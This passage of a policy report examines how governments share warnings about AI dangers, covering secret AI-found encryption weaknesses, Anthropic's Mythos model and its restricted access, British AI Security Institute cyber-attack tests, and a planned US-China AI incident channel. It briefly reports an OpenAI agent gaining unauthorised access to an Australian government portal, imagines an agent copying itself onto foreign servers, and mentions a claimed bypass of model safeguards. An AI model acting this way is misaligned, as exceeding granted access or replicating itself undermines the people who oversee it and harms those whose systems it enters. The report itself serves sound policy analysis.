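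Anthropic had handled the unrelated research differently. It showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published them for others to check, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. It could do this because the results had no practical consequences for today's systems.

#### The reported request to pause

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the US government had been discussing the secret findings since the summer. Google was less involved than the other two. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them complied.

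The New York Times had already reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency wanted any further research to go to a small team working closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the NSA has since pushed back on them, saying it is not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

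In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. They are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

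#### Goldwasser's reply

The companies cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, an article published the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026) supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, and accepts that finders should be careful about what they disclose while defenders prepare. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

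Some evidence supports her view. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. Researchers at universities in Finland and China also credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). This shows that Chinese models are useful for closely related work, though not that anyone in China has found what the American companies found.

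Her argument is weaker against the fear of theft. A pause would leave less for spies to steal, but the benefit would last only until a foreign laboratory made the same discovery independently. In the meantime, defenders would know less about which systems to replace first.

### What other states are owed

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Asked why the details were secret, he referred questions to the NSA. The NCSC issued its own public advice, which pointed to the American advisory. Germany's cybersecurity agency also called for a rapid switch to quantum-safe cryptography,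 according to the German news report *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). It is unclear whether the agency had been told of the discovery privately. States outside such partnerships probably learned of it from the press, months after Washington did.

#### How much the delay cost

Attackers can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already copying messages for this purpose. The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a test of whether a switch to new encryption will come too late. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the old method, and *z* the years until attackers can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, attackers will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret.

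Suppose a country's health records must stay secret for 20 years, replacing their encryption will take 5 years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption 12 years from now. Attackers who copy records sent during the replacement could read them in year 12, between 8 and 13 years too early. If a warning arrives six months late and delays the replacement by the same amount, another six months of records are at risk.

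The harm from delaying disclosure of a cryptographic weakness grows steadily, whereas the number of victims of a fast-spreading worm can double every few hours. It is reasonable for governments to keep a cryptographic weakness secret for a few weeks while they prepare a clear warning, but secrecy from summer to December is harder to justify unless they used the time to make the switch to a replacement easier for everyone.

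An earlier warning might still have made little difference, because it would have helped only countries that acted on it, and many were already planning the switch. A June 2026 order from President Trump gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and the NCSC did not change that date after learning of the discovery.

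#### Three levels of detail

In a warning, a state could tell others that a weakness exists and how to avoid it, which systems to replace first, or how an attack would work. The case for sharing is different for each kind of information.

All states should learn at the same time that a real weakness exists and that a replacement is available. Their citizens depend on the same mathematics, and this information alone gives an attacker little help. The public announcement of 2 December informed all states at once, though it was addressed mainly to American companies and agencies. A rival such as China doesn't need a separate message because it can read the announcement too.

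Hardly anyone needs to know how an attack would work. A ministry can replace a cryptographic method without knowing how to break it, and a leak of the attack's details would put every country that had not finished replacing the method at risk.

The middle level is the difficult one, because a state needs to know how urgent the switch is and where to start. The parties that know most have reacted differently. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to switch their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, while Britain is keeping to 2030. These decisions may be consistent, since a company can change its systems much faster than a country can. But a government deciding whether to replace ten million identity cards next year cannot tell which example to follow.

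Telling a state which methods are affected would answer its question, but would also show attackers where to look. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky, an American researcher, found a flaw in the system that matches website names to internet addresses. On 8 July, many companies released fixes together, and Kaminsky asked other specialists not to speculate about the details for a month. One of them published a largely correct guess after 13 days. Today an attacker could use a capable AI model to try to work out a flaw from the same kind of hint.

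A state can give practical advice without revealing which cryptographic methods are weak. NSA guidance, for example, told operators of the most sensitive US systems to remove several methods without indicating that any was broken. Other governments could use a similar list, ranked by urgency and long enough to hide which entries prompted it, for their own hospitals, banks and identity cards. States whose cybersecurity agencies can keep a secret could receive a fuller explanation in confidence.

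Advice alone will not help everyone equally. Whitehouse noted that post-quantum methods already protect about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the new protection without doing anything. Countries with old equipment that cannot update itself will have to pay for replacements, so they have the most to gain from learning early which replacements they can delay.

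#### Trust and an end date

Other states also have reason to worry about what the United States does with the knowledge in the meantime. The NSA's job includes breaking foreign codes, and it kept the flaw behind EternalBlue for years. A US promise not to use the new weaknesses would be almost impossible to check. China is no better placed to reassure other states. Its foreign ministry called for UN rules on AI-related cybersecurity risks, which it described as a common challenge for all countries, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Yet China's own rules stop researchers from warning foreign governments about unpublished flaws.

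A date for ending the secrecy would help. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder and the maker know when they will publish. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing which product a flaw affects and when the deadline expires, about a week after reporting the flaw and without technical details. The US government and the two companies have not announced a comparable date for the cryptographic weaknesses. Ninety days would be far too short for a switch that takes years, but they could commit to reviewing the secrecy every six months and publishing the details once most important systems have switched.

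## Dangerous capabilities and test results

The ability of AI models to find cryptographic weaknesses is an example of a dangerous capability. The weaknesses of 2026 will stop mattering once everyone has replaced the old methods, but the ability to find such weaknesses will remain, and more models will acquire it.

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of dangerous capabilities from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which gave three examples: making it substantially easier for a non-expert to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and deceiving people to escape their control. Many of the experts they interviewed considered such definitions too vague. If "substantially easier" has no agreed meaning, one company may report everything because it fears liability, while another may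 report nothing because it doubts that the law would protect it.

A capability may justify a warning before anyone has used it. The first developer to reach it may guard its model well, but weaker models often catch up later, and users sometimes make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools. A warning gives other states time to prepare before criminals have the same capability.

### Reporting to the home government

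The first detailed proposals, from 2024, dealt with sharing between developers and their own governments. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse modelled on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. A coordinator inside the US government would receive reports from developers and independent researchers, and pass the serious ones to the agencies able to respond, as long as possible before the public found out. In one of their examples, a developer finds a new hacking ability in a model before releasing it, and the government and the developer use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure.

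Kolt and colleagues suggested sending reports to different agencies depending on the risk, with cyber risks reported to cybersecurity agencies and biological risks to biosecurity agencies. Their proposal could build on President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report their safety test results until President Trump revoked it.

The current American system is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks developers to let the government test their most advanced models before release and rules out any mandatory licence. According to Tech Policy Press, a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, but the final order reduced this to 30. The NSA runs classified benchmarks under the order, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has voluntary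 agreements to test models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The US administration finalised a detailed testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other governments therefore do not know which test results would alarm US officials, or whether those officials would tell them about such results.

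### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

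For many flaws that had no fix yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a longer text. Once the company publishes the text, anyone can check that it produces the same code, which confirms that Anthropic had written it by April. Until then, the code is of no use to an attacker.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This let them find and repair flaws in their own systems. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

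#### Who got access

Because the announcement was public, all states learned of the capability on the same day. Only a few organisations could use the model, however, either to check Anthropic's claims or to search their own software. All eleven named partners were American, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a reprinted New York Times article from April, which also described how governments reacted:

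- **Britain** was the only foreign state with access. Its AI Security Institute tested the model.
- **The European Commission** met Anthropic at least three times but could not agree with the company on how to share the model.
- **Germany** had no access, though the head of its cybersecurity agency met Anthropic staff in San Francisco to learn how the model worked.
- **Canada** had a finance minister who compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.
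- **China and Russia** made no major public statements. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China was not familiar with the model's specifics.

Many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run software in which the model found flaws. They still benefit when the software's makers release fixes, because anyone can install them. For a country without access to the model, the bigger problem is software that only it uses, such as a national tax system, because no Glasswing partner has a reason to search that software for flaws.

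#### How Washington limited access

At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give its Mythos model to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials had security concerns, and reportedly also feared that more users would leave too little computing power for the US government's own use. The plan included organisations in Japan, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*.

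On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be the first EU body to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

Ten days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, so Anthropic shut the models off for all customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to an official, the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen concerned Fable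 5 and had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early partners, including Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, but ENISA lost it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked that trusted partners help shape such controls rather than have them imposed on them. ENISA finally received Mythos 5 in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It already had OpenAI's latest models.

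Access to a model is an unreliable way to keep other states informed, because the developer's government can end that access within hours. A foreign agency with a written summary of the model's abilities can keep using the summary after it loses access.

#### How much time the announcement gave

In April, Anthropic expected other groups to release models with similar hacking abilities within about 18 months. By June it had shortened the estimate to between 6 and 12 months, and warned that some of those models might have no safeguards against misuse. A government that made a two-year plan in April would have had to revise it within weeks. A warning about a capability should therefore include an estimate of when others will have it, and the sender should update that estimate.

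Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to the research group Epoch AI, they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. Most governments could not test the claims themselves.

### How Britain tests American models

Britain's AI Security Institute published its results the week after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one of the two kinds of test it used, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

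The second was a simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps from first exploration to complete takeover. The institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The institute also reported that the results do not show whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize actions that would set off alarms. The model failed a separate simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the institute could not tell whether it could attack the equipment.

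A newer version of Mythos later completed all the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, which means nearly tripling in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

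A workable trigger for a notification could be the first time any model completes one of these tests that all earlier models failed. Officials could date such an event precisely and would not have to argue about what counts as "substantially easier". However, testers would have to keep adding harder tests, because a simulation no longer provides a warning once every new model completes it.

Britain's published results include scores, comparisons with other models, the limits of the tests and advice on basic security, but don't describe how the model carried out each step. A government with no institute of its own can use them for free. The British institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release in June. Anthropic reported afterwards that no tester had found a way around them that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

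Britain's direct access to American models depends on American law as well as the developers' cooperation. The June export controls applied to Britain too.

### Thurnherr's framework

An institute that has tested a model must decide which of its findings to share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a framework for this decision. It concerns what the British and American institutes should tell an international network of similar institutes. Sharing must first have some benefit, such as building trust, helping other institutes improve or bringing them closer to agreement. The institute then asks two questions:

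1. Is the information proprietary or otherwise sensitive?
2. If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or harm national security?

If both answers are clearly no, the institute shares the information. If either is yes, it withholds the information from the network for now. Otherwise, it decides case by case. Thurnherr sorts fourteen kinds of information into these three tiers.

| Tier | What the institute does | Information |
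|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Shares by default | Lessons about running an institute, and its research plans; evaluation standards; risk management standards; testing software; definitions of AI incidents |
| "Gray area" | Decides case by case | Preliminary safety and evaluation research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out; results of tests done after release |
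| "High trust" | Does not share with the network, but may share with a trusted ally | Results of pre-release tests, before the model is out; access to unreleased models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; proprietary information such as model weights, training data and algorithms |

Some of the placements reflect security risks. Evaluation methods are in the middle tier because criminals could copy the techniques testers need to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. A forecast that a model will be good at a certain crime might encourage someone to steal it. Detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies could show thieves where security is weak, although Thurnherr says institutes might share less detailed versions.

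The framework is a sensible way to sort routine information, but it suits warnings less well. Its two questions cover the risks of sharing but not how much harm the recipients could prevent. It would treat a finding that a model can shut down hospital networks the same as a finding that it writes slightly better fraudulent emails, if both were equally secret. It needs a third question about what other states could do with the information before the model's release that they could not do afterward.

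Timing is another difficulty. A pre-release result moves from the third tier to the second when the developer releases the model, so other states may get the result only when they have no time left to prepare. The rule also does not fit Mythos Preview well, because Anthropic never planned a general release.

### One test result at three levels of detail

Thurnherr recommends dividing the categories more finely, and a good first step is to divide them by level of detail. Suppose the British institute had finished its network test of Mythos Preview two weeks before Anthropic announced the model. The institute could have described the result to other states in three ways.

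| Level | What other states would learn | Proprietary or sensitive? | Harmful if leaked? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | A new model can take over a small, poorly defended company network by itself; install updates, limit access and keep logs | No, if it does not identify the developer | Unlikely | Share now |
| Scores | The model's name, 3 successes in 10 attempts, an average of 22 steps out of 32, and where it got stuck | Yes, until the announcement | Unclear | Share after the announcement |
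| Method | The testers' instructions and tools, and a record of every step of the attack | Yes | Yes | Withhold, except perhaps from a trusted ally |

Sharing the headline carries some risk. So few companies build frontier models that recipients might guess which one was involved, and Thurnherr warns that leaked results can point competitors towards promising research. But rivals already knew that models were getting better at hacking, so they would have learned little from the headline. A hospital or ministry could also have acted on the headline alone, since the institute's advice does not depend on the scores.

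The scores help people who have to judge how urgent the threat is, such as officials deciding whether to hire more security staff this year or next. Once Anthropic had announced the model, the main reason for keeping the scores secret was gone, and Britain made them public.

### Early results and the companies' trust

Developers voluntarily let the British and American institutes test unreleased models, so an institute that shares even a headline result might lose some of a company's cooperation if the company did not expect the result to be shared. Thurnherr warns that a company may withhold more information in future if it thinks an institute has mishandled what it provided, and that the institute may not know what to ask for. Other states would also lose out, because an institute without access has no pre-release results to share.

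The argument against sharing results late is that it leaves other states no time to prepare. Suppose a developer gives the US government the full 30 days with a model before releasing it publicly. Verizon's data, discussed earlier, put the median time to repair a flaw that attackers are known to be using at 43 days. At that pace, a foreign organisation that was warned on the first day and began repairs at once would finish 13 days after the release, compared with 43 days if it was warned only on release day. A warning about a capability gives organisations a reason to repair known flaws sooner, although it does not identify new ones.

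The Mythos case offers some evidence that a testing institute can share results without losing a company's trust. The British institute published its scores for Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic still let it test Fable 5 before release. However, the scores supported Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos Preview, and the institute published them only after Anthropic's announcement. A company might react differently if a result embarrassed it or reached foreign governments before its product was on sale.

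Trust matters less where the law can compel a company to cooperate. While the EU was still seeking access to Mythos, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to IAPP. ENISA got access the following month. The Commission credited constructive talks with Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the new powers made a difference.

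An institute without such powers could agree with the developer, before testing begins, on what it will share. The agreement might let the institute send its main finding to named foreign institutes two weeks before release, and the scores once the developer announces the model. The developer would have two days to remove trade secrets from the first message but could not block it. Some developers might refuse these terms, and a small institute would have little power to insist.

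The objection hardly applies to models whose weights are already public. An institute can test these without the developer's permission, so it can't lose access by sharing the results. Criminals can also use the model from the day it is released. If an institute finds a dangerous capability in such a model, it should tell other states the main finding straight away.

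## Telling a rival: the US-China incident channel

American and Chinese companies lead in frontier AI, so each country's government will sometimes be the first to learn of a danger that threatens the other. Each also has a reason to keep quiet, because whatever it reveals may help a competitor. In September 2026 the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### What a state can usefully tell a competitor

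In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). As an American ally, Australia was unlikely to suspect an attack. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an attack, so Washington would have had good reason to explain quickly whose agent it was and how to shut it out. That information would not have helped a Chinese developer build a better model.

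This kind of message is easy to justify because the sender suffers if the rival doesn't have the information, and the rival can do little with it except protect itself. The table applies the same reasoning to other things a government might know.

| What the sender knows | What it gains by telling the rival | How the rival could exploit the message | Should it tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent run by one of its developers has entered the rival's computers | Less risk of retaliation | Slightly, if the agent used a flaw that the sender's own systems share | Yes, at once |
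| Criminals have copied a frontier model's weights | The rival can act against criminals on its territory | Its spies could try to get hold of the copy | Yes, but only how to recognise and block the attacks |
| A group with no state backing is using a model to try to make a pathogen | An epidemic would reach the sender too | It might work out how the sender found the group | Yes, without the source |
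| An unreleased model has passed a hacking test that all earlier models failed | Little, unless criminals will soon have the same ability | It learns what is possible and which company to spy on | Only what the sender is ready to publish |
| A widely used program has a flaw that nobody has fixed | Little until there is a fix | It could use the flaw against the sender | Not yet |

Stolen model weights are the hardest case. If Washington told Beijing that a copy of an American model was circulating among criminals, Chinese agencies might arrest the thieves, buy the copy from them, or both. A notice that described the criminals' attacks with the model, but not who held the copy, would still help Chinese hospitals defend themselves.

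### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

The Biden administration and the Chinese government held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. That department manages regional relations, so it has little reason to employ people who know how to test AI models.

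Later that year, in Lima, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the new round of talks. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it.

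More than two years passed without official talks, which Xiao finds remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents had occurred. President Trump then visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House made no formal announcement at the time, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more or less confirmed the plan in interviews and remarks.

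The two sides described the purpose differently. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the good of all countries. Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. He expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, but they did not. Quartz (2026) reported that in late July the governments had still not settled the date, place, agenda or participants, and that China expected to need another month to decide which ministries to send.

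Chinese state media and commentators doubted American motives, according to Asia Times (2026). They argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. They pointed out that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, and predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced.

### Two versions of one agreement

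The idea of an incident channel became public on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington. After talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). He argued that the two leading AI powers should be more open with each other, as states are about other activities that cross borders. China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

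Xi's visit ended on 25 September. Late that evening, Washington time, the White House published the US account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese text, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September, with AI as the seventh item. ChinaTechNews printed both passages on AI, which are nearly identical. The table shows the small differences.

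| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

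"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the two governments presumably use it that way in their agreement. But superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human abilities, and under that definition none of the break-ins of 2026 would qualify as an incident. A future administration that dropped Trump's term could read the agreement in this narrower way, so the detailed rules for the channel ought to define the term.

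The change from Bessent's proposal matters more. He had spoken of a notification mechanism for incidents affecting national security, but the agreed texts provide for a "communication channel" and leave out national security. A notification mechanism normally specifies when each side should send a message, while a channel only gives them a way to send one. Under the published wording, either government could stay silent about a serious incident it knew of without breaking the agreement.

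The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government has explained how it would relate to the AI channel. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on crisis mechanisms and working-level contacts as an attempt to prolong stability between the two countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

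### What happened in November

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, he said the two sides were still setting up the channel. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported that the dialogue as a whole was still being set up.

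Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China gave a more general account, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

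It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November it was still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen touched on AI and might count as an exchange of views, but presidents do not work out the procedures for an incident channel. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

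The Shenzhen understanding is a promise of restraint in the use of weapons. It does not replace the channel, because neither government has to tell the other anything to keep that promise.

### What the two governments have left undefined

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Saturday in Beijing, which is Friday afternoon in Washington, a Chinese developer discovers that one of its AI agents is copying itself onto servers in Ohio. The developer's night staff need to know whether this is serious enough to wake an official, and which official. That official needs to know whom to contact in Washington. The American who receives the message needs to know whether to reply within the hour or after the weekend.

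Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and prompt warnings, but neither he nor the published agreement defines those words. EconoTimes points out that no public statement identifies who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The agreement also sets no deadline for sending a message or answering one.

The governments also have not announced whether the channel covers military AI, whether a company may use it directly, or whether Washington may pass a Chinese warning to Britain or Japan. The last question would matter to a Chinese official deciding whether to report the agent in Ohio, because telling Washington might in practice mean telling all its allies.

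Some of these details may exist in confidential documents. A list of duty officers' telephone numbers could stay secret without harm, but developers can't respond to a trigger they have never seen, so at least that part of the rules has to be shared with the companies.

### The IAPS designs

Researchers at the think tank IAPS have published two designs that would fill many of these gaps. Elmgren and Koh designed the channel itself before the September agreement. Godek and Elmgren designed a standing dialogue that would surround it.

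Elmgren and Koh would have civilians run the channel, because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. In one version, the State Department would lead on the American side. It already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in the 1980s to exchange notices about missiles and arms control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would supply technical knowledge, since it is the developers' main contact in government and already tests models for them. A senior diplomat could direct the American office, with a deputy from CAISI.

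On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, which oversees security assessments of models before their release. The regulator might lead, because it has technical staff and close links to the country's leaders. Its officials could pass a warning to engineers without first sending it up the political hierarchy.

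Messages would be voluntary and technical. Elmgren and Koh chose "notification" over "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands. Neither side would use the channel to exchange intelligence, argue about AI policy or attribute an incident to anyone. It would cover sudden emergencies and leave slower problems to other forums.

The rule against attribution would save time, because identifying who was responsible for an attack can take months. Taken literally, though, it would prohibit the most useful message, which is "this agent belongs to one of our companies, and nobody ordered it to attack you". A more workable rule would let each government identify its own country's systems but not attribute attacks to the other's.

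Civilian hosts also have a drawback, because a diplomat and a small testing centre might not know about the most serious dangers or might lack permission to mention them. In the United States, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of frontier models, and it learned of the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 long before the public did. The hosts would need standing authority to obtain certain facts from the intelligence agencies and pass them on.

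Godek and Elmgren would give the standing dialogue four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

They model the channel on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can keep talking when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, some of them military. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world,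 such as an armed drone that strays across a border.

The September agreement covers part of this. The dialogue could serve the second function and the channel is a start on the third, but neither text mentions shared definitions or a review after an incident. Definitions should come first, because two duty officers cannot follow a procedure for "serious" incidents if they understand the word differently. In the review, each side would compare an earlier notice with its own records and learn whether to believe the next one.

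### Hotlines that nobody answered

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had picked the target by mistake, using outdated maps. Elmgren and Koh record that nobody in Beijing answered calls on the hotline from Washington, and a week passed before President Jiang Zemin spoke to President Clinton. Nobody in Beijing answered the hotline in April 2001 either, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan and the Chinese pilot died.

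These precedents are discouraging because the AI channel is meant for exactly such cases, in which one country has harmed the other and wants to explain that it was an accident. China also left a later link between the two defence ministries dormant in 2022, when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when the United States found a Chinese balloon over its territory. Neither government formally suspended the link, but after Pelosi's visit China cancelled several related military talks, which made the link effectively unusable.

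The defence link is also slow, because setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice. In the earlier example of an attack on 100,000 vulnerable machines, the number of infected machines would grow from 100 to about 20,400 during that wait, even allowing for the slowdown as uninfected machines become scarce.

An AI channel could avoid some of these failures by relying on written notices rather than calls. Refusing a call is a public way to show anger, and a leader who accepts one soon after an insult may look weak at home. A written notice arrives whether or not anyone replies, so Chinese engineers could block the addresses listed in an American message while their foreign ministry stayed silent. They would have a strong motive to read it because an AI agent might still be doing damage, whereas in 1999 there was nothing left for China to stop.

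The other remedy is frequent use. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues mainly that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis comes. The nuclear centres give some support to the idea that routine can keep a channel working when relations worsen, though only for a time. Washington and Moscow exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under their last arms control treaty, New START, and kept exchanging them for a year after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia stopped in 2023, when it suspended its part in the treaty, although it said it would still announce missile launches under an older agreement.

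China has given such notices when it saw an advantage in doing so. In September 2024 it notified the United States shortly before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the warning.

One easy routine would be a monthly test message, with a reply due within an hour. If Beijing answered promptly for two years and then stopped during a dispute over Taiwan, Washington would at least learn that the channel was closed before it needed to send something urgent.

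### Engineers or diplomats

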